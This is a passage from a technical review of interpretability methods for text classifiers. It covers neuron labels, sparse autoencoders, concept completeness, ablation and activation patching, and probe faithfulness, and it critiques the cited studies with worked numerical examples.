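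NeuronScope found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in layers of two smaller models. But these concepts can overlap. All six final descriptions of one Llama neuron are about program code, and two of them describe the start of a comment. The averages also cover only the 200 neurons that activated most often in each layer, which may well respond to more concepts than the rest. The results therefore suggest that one description is often too few, but they are weaker evidence of how many concepts a typical neuron has.

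Adding a description to a neuron's list can't lower the list's recall, so a long enough list will always look complete. The whole list therefore needs a precision test, just as a single label does.

### Labels that depend on the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". The examples printed from a collection of novels are about people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. These datasets suggest clear but unrelated labels for the same neuron.

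Across four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. But they also saw a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. An easily named pattern is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the neuron for that concept.

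Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the problem partly to how BERT represents sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, so the ones at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the group of sentences at the far end of a direction changes from one dataset to another. Annotators are also quick to see patterns, which adds to the effect.

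They advise checking a label on several datasets. For the news classifier, these could include articles from another decade and from local newspapers. A label that holds on only one dataset may still be good enough if the classifier will never be used on other data, but it should be reported with the name of that dataset.

### Neurons that respond to an absence

A neuron may also activate more strongly because something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers its activation. A network can do this with a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, plus some other source of positive activation. For example, a neuron in the news classifier might compute

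z = c − s,  activation = ReLU(z)

where c measures signs of a court case and s measures signs of sport.

| Article | c | s | z | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud trial | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Footballer's trial | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Match report | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Weather report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The articles with the highest activations would all be ordinary court cases, with no sign that sport affects the neuron. The match report and the weather report have the same activation after ReLU, although only the match report contains something that suppresses the neuron.

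A label with NOT, like those of Mu and Andreas, doesn't establish that the negated concept lowers the neuron's activation. "Court cases and not sport" can have a high overlap with the neuron's activations just because court cases and sport seldom occur together in the dataset.

Hesse and colleagues recommend looking for the inputs that give the lowest z, before ReLU sets negative values to zero. In this example, those would be match reports. They also suggest calculating attributions for a category on inputs from other categories. If signs of sport in Sports articles get negative scores for World, the classifier may be using the absence of sport as evidence for World. They caution that attributions are noisy and that a negative score isn't proof.

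Their experiments used image classifiers, so it is still unclear how common such neurons are in text classifiers. Choi and colleagues examined both the highest and lowest activations in a language model whose neurons can have negative activations. One neuron's highest activations were on text about the east coast and the eastern Sierra, and its lowest were on text about the Pacific Northwest. A description based only on the top texts would have missed the link to the Pacific Northwest. For the news classifier, a researcher who suspects that sport suppresses a neuron can rewrite several reports of fraud trials so that the defendant is a footballer, and see whether the activation falls.

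## Are combinations of neurons better units than single neurons?

A neuron that responds to both court cases and tennis may belong to a set of neurons that together keep the two concepts apart. Suppose two neurons in the news classifier have these activations:

| Story about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a court case | 2 | 0 |
| company profits | 0 | 2 |
| tennis | 2 | 2 |

Each neuron responds to two unrelated concepts, so neither has a simple label, but combinations of the two are easier to label. Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 is above 1 only for court cases, and their sum is above 3 only for tennis. However, a story about a company on trial for faking its profits would probably have activations of 2 and 2, the same as a tennis report. Two neurons can represent three concepts this way only if the concepts rarely occur together.

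According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this on a large scale. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

h = Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ

where h is the list of activations, each fⱼ is the direction of one concept, and aⱼ is the amount of that concept in the text. There are far more directions than neurons, but almost all the amounts are zero for any one text. If the hypothesis is right, researchers should look for the directions. Probes and TCAV can find a direction only for a concept that somebody has already labelled, so several methods try to find directions from the activations alone.

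### Factoring the activations

COCKATIEL uses non-negative matrix factorisation. Put the activations of n articles into a table A with one row per article and one column per neuron. The method looks for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers, whose product is as close to A as possible:

A ≈ U W

Each row of W is a concept direction, and each row of U shows how much of each concept is in one article. The user chooses how many concepts to look for.

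*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes two further steps. COCKATIEL ranks the concepts by their total Sobol indices. For concept i, this index is

Sᵢ = E[ Var(score | all other concepts fixed) ] / Var(score)

or the share of the variation in a category's score that depends on concept i, alone or together with others. A query-only attribution method then scores how much each piece of the text contributed to the concept. Jourdan and colleagues report that COCKATIEL's concepts matched human ones better than those of earlier methods in sentiment analysis.

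Factorisation can miss a concept even when the product U W reproduces every activation exactly. In the two-neuron example, the only exact solution with two concepts has the neurons themselves as its directions, so it represents tennis as a mixture of court cases and company profits rather than as its own concept.

ConceptSHAP, by Yeh and colleagues, chooses concepts based on how well they preserve the classifier's accuracy. It then uses Shapley values to divide this accuracy score among the concepts, with concepts in place of words.

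HI-Concept, by Zhao and colleagues, also trains a network to rebuild the activations from a set of concepts. Its training objective rewards concepts whose removal changes the classifier's output, so the method should do well on tests of that effect.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

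z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z holds the feature activations, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The function σ is often ReLU. Training makes the following loss small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets its strength.

In the two-neuron example, an SAE could have three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could rebuild a tennis story by setting the first two features to 2 each, for a penalty of 4λ, or by setting the third to 2.83, for a penalty of 2.83λ. The second option has a lower penalty, so tennis gets its own feature.

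A TopK SAE directly controls the number of active features by keeping the k highest-scoring features and setting the rest to zero. If the encoder uses the same three directions, the scores for a tennis story are 2, 2 and 2.83. With k = 1, only the tennis feature remains. For a court story, the scores are 2, 0 and 1.41, so only the court feature remains.

Korznikov and colleagues give 16, 32 and 64 as typical ratios of features to neurons. At a ratio of 32, the news classifier's 64-neuron layer would have 2,048 features, and each would need a label, just as a neuron does.

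### Completeness

A set of concepts is complete if it contains everything the classifier needs for its predictions. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, measure this by recovery accuracy. They replace the activations h with the rebuilt version ĥ, run the rest of the classifier, and count how often the label stays the same:

recovery accuracy = (texts where g(ĥ) and g(h) give the same label) / (all texts)

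If 7,372 of the 7,600 AG News test articles keep their label, recovery accuracy is 97%. This measure compares each label with the classifier's own, so the rebuilt version has to reproduce the classifier's mistakes too.

High recovery accuracy is easy to reach close to the output. Only three directions in the last layer of the news classifier can affect its probabilities, so three concepts that merely separate the four categories could recover every label without helping a developer understand why an article belongs in Business.

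Kůr and colleagues prove a guarantee that applies to any method that extracts concepts and rebuilds the activations from them:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

Reconstruction error is the typical distance between h and ĥ, and fidelity error is the typical difference between the outputs g(h) and g(ĥ). Both are root-mean-square averages over texts. Completeness error is the error that would remain after replacing g with the best possible function of the concept amounts. L is the largest factor by which g can magnify a change in the activations. For one category's score in a linear last layer, L is the length of the weight vector wₖ. If that length is 1.5 and the reconstruction error is 0.2, the fidelity error for the score is at most 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

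Concept attributions add up when the decoder and g are both linear. Concept j then contributes zⱼ (wₖ · dⱼ) to the score of category k, where dⱼ is the concept's direction. Occlusion and gradient times input both give this value. They can't disagree as they do over "good" in "not good", because a linear function has no interactions between its inputs. The contributions plus a constant equal the rebuilt score, which differs from the true score only because of reconstruction error. The contributions add up this way for raw scores but not for probabilities, because the step from scores to probabilities isn't linear.

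Kůr and colleagues tested the guarantee on an image classifier. It held every time, but the limit was loose. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit just before the last layer and about a tenth of it further back. Because the guarantee applies only to an average, it also can't ensure that any particular article keeps its label.

The guarantee concerns outputs and doesn't establish what a concept means. The news classifier's 64 neurons are a perfectly complete set of concepts, because they rebuild the activations without error. Completeness therefore can't show that directions are better units than neurons. It is most useful for comparing sets with the same small number of concepts.

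### ClassifSAE and its competitors

Le Bail and colleagues made such a comparison. Their own method, ClassifSAE, is a TopK SAE with two additions. They train a small classifier together with the SAE to reproduce the original model's labels from a subset of the features, which pushes task-relevant features into that subset. They also penalise any feature that is active on more than 10% of the texts in a training batch. The SAE's input is one list of activations per text, taken at BERT's whole-text marker or, in a generative model, at the token before the label.

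They compared five methods on seven language models, from BERT with 110 million weights to a Llama model with 8 billion, and on four datasets: AG News, film reviews and two collections of tweets. They used each method to look for 20 concepts. The table gives averages over the datasets for the smallest and largest models. "Flipped" is the share of labels that change when researchers remove one concept from the rebuilt activations of texts where that concept is active. ICA is independent component analysis, an older statistical method for separating mixed signals.

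| Method | BERT: recovery | BERT: flipped | BERT: coherence | Llama: recovery | Llama: flipped | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 93.6% | 3.7% | 0.04 |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 0.25 | 89.2% | 2.4% | 0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 98.3% | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| TopK SAE | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 88.9% | 16.0% | 0.07 |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 96.4% | 17.6% | 0.37 |

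On BERT, HI-Concept's concepts had three times as much effect on the label as ClassifSAE's, but were much less coherent. On Llama, ClassifSAE beat HI-Concept on both measures, though HI-Concept had the larger effect on all six other models. Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE had the higher coherence for every pair of model and dataset, but in their own results ConceptSHAP's average coherence on Llama is slightly higher than ClassifSAE's, so the claim and the average can't both be right.

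The flipped-label figures also favour concepts that are rarely active. For Llama, HI-Concept's concepts were active on 61% of texts and ClassifSAE's on 10%. If removing an inactive concept changes nothing, removing a typical HI-Concept concept flips roughly 0.073 × 0.61 = 4.5% of all labels, compared with 0.176 × 0.10 = 1.8% for ClassifSAE. The figures in the table are suited to explaining a single article, where only the active concepts matter. For finding the concepts with the most influence over the whole dataset, HI-Concept would be the better choice despite its lower figure in the table.

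Training ClassifSAE on AG News with the Llama model took about 14 minutes, compared with 46 for ConceptSHAP and 84 for HI-Concept. ClassifSAE is faster because it works from saved activations and labels, while the other two methods have to run the later layers of the language model repeatedly during training.

### What the coherence score measures

To calculate the coherence of a concept, Le Bail and colleagues first split the test texts into those where it is active and those where it isn't. They turn each active text into a list of numbers with Sentence-BERT, a separate network that gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The concept's score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of active texts:

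coherence = average over pairs of (eᵢ · eⱼ) / (|eᵢ| |eⱼ|)

where eᵢ is the list for text i. The scores in the table are standardised, so 0.45 means that two texts with the same active concept are 0.45 standard deviations more alike than an average pair from the dataset.

The coherence score depends partly on how often a concept is active. ICA's concepts are active on every text, so their score is calculated over all pairs of texts in the dataset and is close to zero. A concept active on 61% of texts can't score much higher. ClassifSAE's penalty limits its concepts to about 10% of texts, which probably accounts for some of its lead. Scoring every method's concepts on their top 10% of texts would be fairer.

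Texts can also be similar for reasons other than the concept the classifier uses. Suppose a feature is active on 50 stories about comets and planets, all of them from SPACE.com. Sentence-BERT would give them high similarity scores, and a reader would label the feature "astronomy", but the classifier may be using the SPACE.com tag. If the feature were also active on SPACE.com stories about budgets, court cases and company profits, its coherence score would fall, even though it would be a purer detector of the tag. The score measures how similar a feature's texts are according to another network, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

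Le Bail and colleagues show that the concepts can be narrower than the classifier's categories. In a model fine-tuned on AG News, they found concepts they call "Tech-Corporations" and "Cybersecurity-Spam". A developer would learn more from these than from one feature for the whole Sci/Tech category.

### SAE features against plain probes

If SAE features correspond to real concepts, they should make good inputs for a probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they picked the SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with those of five ordinary kinds of probe trained on the raw activations.

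In one experiment, a simulated researcher tried every method on each task and kept the one that did best on validation data. When SAE probes were among the options, the researcher chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly.

An SAE can't add information to the activations, so a plain probe was likely to perform better when given plenty of balanced data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested harder settings, in which they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. They also generalised worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

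Probing for a labelled concept may be the wrong use of an SAE. A probe needs labels, while an SAE can suggest concepts that nobody thought to label, such as a news classifier's dependence on a source tag. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAE features to look for spurious correlations and faulty datasets. They found some, but could then find the same ones with simpler methods. They accept that SAEs may still be useful for other tasks, but their results make it hard to justify training an SAE when the concept is already known and labelled.

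### SAEs with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues question whether SAEs find a network's real concepts. They began with artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations and counted how many of the true directions each one found.

When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. However, three of them found only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the TopK SAE found 43%. When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% and the others found almost none. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions, though the TopK result shows that this problem varies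 with the SAE's design.

For real language models, where nobody knows the true directions, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions were partly random. In the version that came closest to the ordinary SAE, each feature's direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model's output.

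This baseline is less random than it sounds, because training can still change its features a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part 0.6 times its length, so it could reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target that began at right angles to it. For comparison, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in a layer of 2,304 numbers, as in one of the models they used.

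The stricter baseline, which never changes the random directions, is better evidence. It scored 0.57–0.62 at editing facts, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the ordinary SAE, so learning the directions helped. But in one setting, both scored 0.70 at probing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right. An SAE that clearly beats the random versions has better evidence behind it, and the comparison takes little enough compute to become routine. Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with four other methods but not with random directions, so it is unclear how much of ClassifSAE's coherence comes from learning its directions.

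Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* that concepts extracted after training, by any method, may be unfaithful because they were absent from training. This is too strong, since a news classifier can learn to use mentions of money without anyone labelling them. They propose a classifier that predicts from concepts, which doesn't help to explain a classifier already in use.

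### Features that disappear when the wording changes

A feature is of little use in an explanation if it stops being active when somebody rephrases the text. In a TopK SAE, this can happen even when the activations change little. Suppose k = 2 and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, so the first two are active. If a paraphrase changes the scores to 5.0, 3.0 and 3.1, the third feature replaces the second, although each of their scores has changed by only 0.1.

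Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and looked separately at rare features, those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time. Rare features stayed active 64.5% of the time with k = 32, but only 49.7% with k = 128. The number of features in the SAE made little difference. Increasing k also made the reconstruction more accurate, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone would give less stable features.

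The features that disappeared were mostly close to the cutoff. Among the active features nearest to it, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. The researchers then added a training objective that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors on paraphrases, which raised the stability of rare features by 8.83 percentage points. Some of the remaining instability may be appropriate, because a feature for a particular word should disappear when a paraphrase removes that word.

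SAE features can also change between training runs. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Neurons have the advantage that two researchers who examine the same classifier will be looking at the same neurons, even if they disagree about the labels.

### Small groups of existing neurons

Whether single neurons are sensible units depends on the layer. If no function in a layer acts on each neuron separately, a developer could rotate the activations and reverse the rotation in the next layer's weights. Every output would stay the same, but every neuron would respond to different texts, so the original neurons have no special status. A function such as ReLU prevents this because it acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with individual neurons.

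In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the neurons inside a layer's feed-forward block, taken just after the nonlinearity, with the block's outputs, which are weighted combinations of those neurons. They studied how a Llama model chooses the verb after a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind of unit, they ranked the units by an attribution score, kept the highest and set the rest to their average activations. They needed about 100 times fewer neurons than outputs to preserve the model's choice of verb.

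With a better attribution method, about 200 inner neurons were enough to reproduce the choice almost perfectly, similar to the number of SAE features needed. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Earlier comparisons represented neurons by the block's outputs, which probably made SAEs look better than they were. The result is compatible with the findings of Le Bail and colleagues, because they took their concepts from the sums that pass between a generative model's layers, where directions are the more natural unit.

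The two hundred neurons involved in one choice of verb are still a combination, and Arora and colleagues say that such circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for ways to group the neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) present one in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran ten million prompts through a Llama model with 8 billion weights, recorded which neurons had the highest attribution for each prediction, and linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance. An algorithm then divided the resulting network into groups.

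One group has six neurons in six layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". On prompts ending in "an", the model gave its most likely next word an average probability of 0.57. Removing the six neurons changed that probability by 0.42 on average. When the researchers instead kept these six neurons and four others that are important for many kinds of prompt, and removed the rest of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in those layers, the probability changed by only 0.08.

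Such groups of neurons cover a limited part of what the model does. A group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. These results are for next-word prediction, and a classifier with four categories might be simpler or might distribute its computation differently.

The neurons in the "an" group seem to promote the same outcome. Removing any one of them barely affects the prediction, but removing several disrupts it. The seven neurons that Das and colleagues labelled with Iraq, the Gaza Strip and Baghdad may also work as a single unit. If so, a test that removes only one of them could wrongly suggest that the classifier doesn't use the concept.

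## Does changing the units found inside the classifier change its output?

Seven neurons in Das and colleagues' news classifier are labeled "Iraq", but the label doesn't show whether they affect which stories the classifier assigns to World. To find out, a researcher has to change the neurons' activations, run the rest of the network and compare the outputs. Amnesic probing does this with directions, and the same approach works for single neurons, groups of neurons and SAE features.

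### Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, the researcher runs the classifier on a text, replaces one or more activations with a fixed value, and lets the later layers compute the output. The fixed value is usually zero or the neuron's average over a dataset. But if a neuron's activation is between 4 and 6 on every news story, setting it to zero puts the network in a state it has never been in, and the label may change for that reason alone. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most activations.

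In activation patching, the replacement value comes from another text. Suppose a researcher wants to know why the classifier labels "A court fined the bank" Business, and uses "A court fined the striker", which it labels Sports, for comparison. The steps are:

1. Run the classifier on the striker sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the bank sentence, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones.
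3. Let every later layer recompute its activations from the altered ones.
4. Compare the output with the outputs for the two unaltered sentences.

If the Business label disappears, the original values of those activations were necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction noising. In denoising, the researcher does the reverse, copying activations from the bank sentence into the run on the striker sentence. If the label changes to Business, the copied activations were sufficient. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, also links noising to necessity and denoising to sufficiency. According to *reward-lens*, zero ablation always takes the network outside its normal range.

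Restoring neurons and corrupting them can give different answers. If the classifier needs both neuron A and neuron B to recognise a Business story, restoring only one doesn't recover the prediction, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either neuron is enough, restoring one recovers the prediction, but corrupting one has no effect because the other is still intact.

Patching tests only what differs between the two texts. Both sentences mention a court and a fine, so the experiment can't reveal neurons that respond to those. Showing that a set of activations is sufficient to transfer the label is informative only when the set is small. Copying all 64 activations of the news classifier's last layer always transfers the label, because the output depends on nothing else.

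### Why redundancy can hide an effect

If we ignore the other two categories, the classifier chooses World when the World score minus the Business score is positive. Suppose that for a story about Baghdad, each of the seven Iraq neurons adds 1 to this difference and everything else contributes −2. The difference is then +5, so the classifier chooses World. Suppose also that for a Business story in which all seven neurons are at zero, the difference is −2, so the classifier chooses Business.

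| Change | Difference before | Difference after | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| World story, one Iraq neuron set to zero | +5 | +4 | World |
| World story, three set to zero | +5 | +2 | World |
| World story, all seven set to zero | +5 | −2 | Business |
| Business story, one copied from the World story | −2 | −1 | Business |
| Business story, three copied from the World story | −2 | +1 | World |

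Changing three of the neurons is enough to switch the classifier's label for the Business story to World. But ablating the same three doesn't change the World story's label, so an ablation test based only on label changes would miss them.

The arithmetic behind the two tests is different. If neuron i has weight wᵢ in this score difference, then

change from patching = wᵢ · (activation on the source text − activation on the target text)

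change from zero ablation = −wᵢ · (activation on the target text)

Ablating an Iraq neuron in the Business story has no effect because the neuron is already at zero, but patching it adds 1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified network. Without further assumptions, the size of the ablation effect doesn't limit the size of the patching effect, or vice versa, and redundancy produces units that are sufficient but not necessary.

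Some networks also compensate for an ablated component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components in language models that do little until another component fails. In one study they cite, the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the measured effect of the ablation was only about 30% of what the component had contributed. Neurons in the last layer of the news classifier can't compensate for one another, because none of them receives another's output, but compensation is possible in earlier layers.

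### Detecting AI-written text with frozen BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, applied both tests to classifiers that separate human writing from AI writing. They didn't train BERT for the task. For each of six text generators, they ran BERT on 7,500 texts, half of them written by people, and saved its 768 activations at the whole-text marker after each of its 12 layers. The classifier was a logistic regression on all 9,216 activations, and it classified 90.5% to 98.8% of texts correctly, depending on the generator.

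To find the important neurons, they trained a second logistic regression with a strong L1 penalty 15 times, using different splits of the data. Between 45 and 62 neurons per generator, less than 1% of the total, had non-zero weights in at least 12 of the 15 runs. For patching and ablation, they used the full set selected in each run (53 to 92 neurons).

Patching replaced the selected activations of a human text with those of an AI text, or vice versa. Both texts came from the same domain, such as news or book extracts. The last column of the table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when the same neurons were set to their average activations instead.

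| Generator | Human → AI flips | Same, random neurons | AI → human flips | Accuracy lost to ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% | 0.08% | 0.65% | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 3.13% | 0.32% | 2.41% | 0.11 |
| MPT | 1.52% | 0.14% | 1.36% | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 1.73% | 0.12% | 1.35% | 0.10 |
| LLaMA | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.92% | 0.11 |
| Cohere | 8.15% | 0.79% | 5.74% | 1.06 |

Patching the selected neurons flipped the labels of 10 to 16 times as many human texts as patching random sets of the same size. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the selected neurons are sufficient to drive the classifier's AI predictions. They argue that this ratio matters more than the percentage of texts flipped, because the patch changes under 1% of the classifier's input values. The ratio is good evidence that these neurons matter more than random ones, but "sufficient" is too strong because the patch leaves the label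 unchanged in 92% to 99% of cases. Patching only the neuron with the largest L1 weight flipped between 0.02% and 0.13% of human texts.

Random neurons are also a weak baseline. The L1 penalty selects neurons that help separate human from AI texts, so swapping their values between the two classes will usually move the score further than swapping values that hardly differ. A harder test would compare the selected neurons with others whose values differ just as much between the classes.

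### Patching without re-running BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald encoded each text once, saved the activations, and used them for all their later experiments. They therefore skipped step 3 of the procedure above. When they replaced a neuron in BERT's third layer, layers 4 to 12 kept the values that BERT had computed from the original text. The experiment changed the input to a logistic regression but did not change BERT's computation.

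The effect of a patch on the log-odds of "AI" is then a sum that anyone with the weights can calculate:

Σ wᵢ · (AI text's activation − human text's activation)

In one example, patching 62 neurons raised the classifier's probability that a human-written news article was AI-written from 0.007 to 0.654. This increase of about 5.6 in log-odds equals the sum of 62 products, one for each neuron. The example isn't typical, because the same round of patching changed the classifier's label for only 47 of 750 human-written texts.

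The results don't show whether BERT uses these neurons to compute anything, or what would happen if a change in layer 3 could spread to the later layers, which might amplify or cancel it. The patched vector may also be one that BERT could never produce, because its early entries come partly from one text while its later entries still reflect another. Choosing source texts from the same domain doesn't prevent this.

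Blicharz and Grunwald describe the signal as easy to inject and hard to erase. Some of that contrast comes from how they measured it. They rescaled every neuron's activation to average zero and used equal numbers of human and AI texts, so a neuron that averages +m on AI texts averages −m on human ones. Patching moves it by 2m on average, while ablation moves it by only m. They also counted flipped labels for patching but net accuracy for ablation. On a test set of 1,500 texts, an ablation that caused ten errors and corrected nine others would lower accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, even though it changed 19 labels.

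Another of their tests gives better evidence of redundancy. A new logistic regression trained on the stable neurons alone reached 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, while the original regression lost almost no accuracy without the selected neurons. So both the selected neurons and the rest of the activations contain most of the information needed for the task.

The study provides less evidence about what the neurons respond to. For each generator, Blicharz and Grunwald correlated the ten stable neurons with the largest weights with four simple properties of the text, such as average word length. The strongest correlations were between 0.41 and 0.54 in absolute value, so a label like "long words" would leave most of a neuron's variation unexplained.

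### Neurons that a probe needs and the model doesn't

In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, a thesis on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, D'Souza (2026) changed both a probe and the network it reads. The probe received the attention-head activations for a stereotypical sentence and its opposite, and had to identify which was which. Its accuracy was about 73% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. D'Souza ranked the neurons by their Shapley values for the probe. Removing about the top 5% lowered the probe's accuracy to chance.

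D'Souza then set the highest-ranked neurons to zero inside the language models. This barely changed the models' preference for stereotypical sentences, even though the probe needed those neurons. The share of sentence pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the stereotypical version, where 50% is neutral, fell from 55.97% to 55.85% for GPT-2 and from 58.22% to 57.68% for Llama.

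D'Souza hypothesises that the signal survives because many other neurons carry the same bias. That is possible, but the probe may instead be detecting words that often appear in stereotypes. A probe on GPT-2's word embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, was also right 73% of the time. In addition, a language model estimates a word's probability before it processes the word, whereas the probe uses activations from the whole sentence, including those computed after the word. The neurons that respond to a stereotypical word may therefore not be the ones that raise its probability.

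A simpler search in the thesis ranked neurons by the ratio of their activation on stereotypical words to their activation on other words. Some ratios exceeded 700,000, but a ratio becomes very large whenever its denominator is close to zero, so these neurons may not be special. Ablating the top 100 neurons of each type one at a time changed the likelihood of the stereotype by 0.03% or less on average.

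Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, had already warned that a model may not use the information a neuron encodes. They used three methods to rank multilingual BERT's neurons for grammatical properties, such as number and tense, in nine languages. Two methods used probes, and the third scored each neuron by how much its average activation differed between, say, singular and plural words.

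Antverg and Belinkov then modified the top-ranked neurons and measured how BERT's word predictions changed with respect to the property. Ranking neurons by the simple difference in averages wasn't the best method for training probes, but the neurons it found were used more by the model than those found by either probe-based ranking. They conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but aren't the same. They also found cases where one kind of probe did better with a random or deliberately reversed ranking than another kind did with its own best ranking. High probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence even that a ranking is good.

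SAE features can have the same gap. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 Small while it completed sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to". Some features were highly active only when a particular name was the right answer. With 15 of them ablated together, the model still got 98% of prompts right, which Munigety attributes to redundant pathways. But the ten most selective features belong to ten different names, and ablating one had essentially no effect on prompts where the answer was another name. Most of the 15 were probably irrelevant to any one prompt, so the result is weak evidence of redundancy.

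When Munigety changed the sentence pattern, the features remained active, but the average effect of ablating a feature on the model's raw score for that feature's own name fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A researcher who confirms that a neuron's label holds on new texts should therefore also measure the neuron's effect on those texts.

### SHAP scores for SAE features

Ablating thousands of features one by one is slow, so an attribution method that could predict the results would save time. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether such methods can do this, using GPT-2 Small and sentences from film reviews. They used an SAE to turn the activations at the last token of each sentence into 32,768 features, then trained two probes to predict sentiment from the features. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural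 network that used only 116 of the features. They then scored the features for each probe with SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input.

To measure a feature's real effect, they increased its activation, ran the rest of GPT-2, and recorded the change in how likely "wonderful" was, relative to "awful", as the next word. They compared the scores with these effects using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the table, "importance" compares the sizes of scores and effects, and "direction" also takes their signs into account.

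| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The three attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with GPT-2, with correlations between the methods of 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural-network probe. After correction for the number of tests, only the importance results of 0.26 and 0.28 and the direction result of 0.41 were significant. Xie and Al-Moubayed also drew ten random samples of 20 features, and no result remained significant after correction across all ten. However, 20 features is too few to detect correlations of this size reliably.

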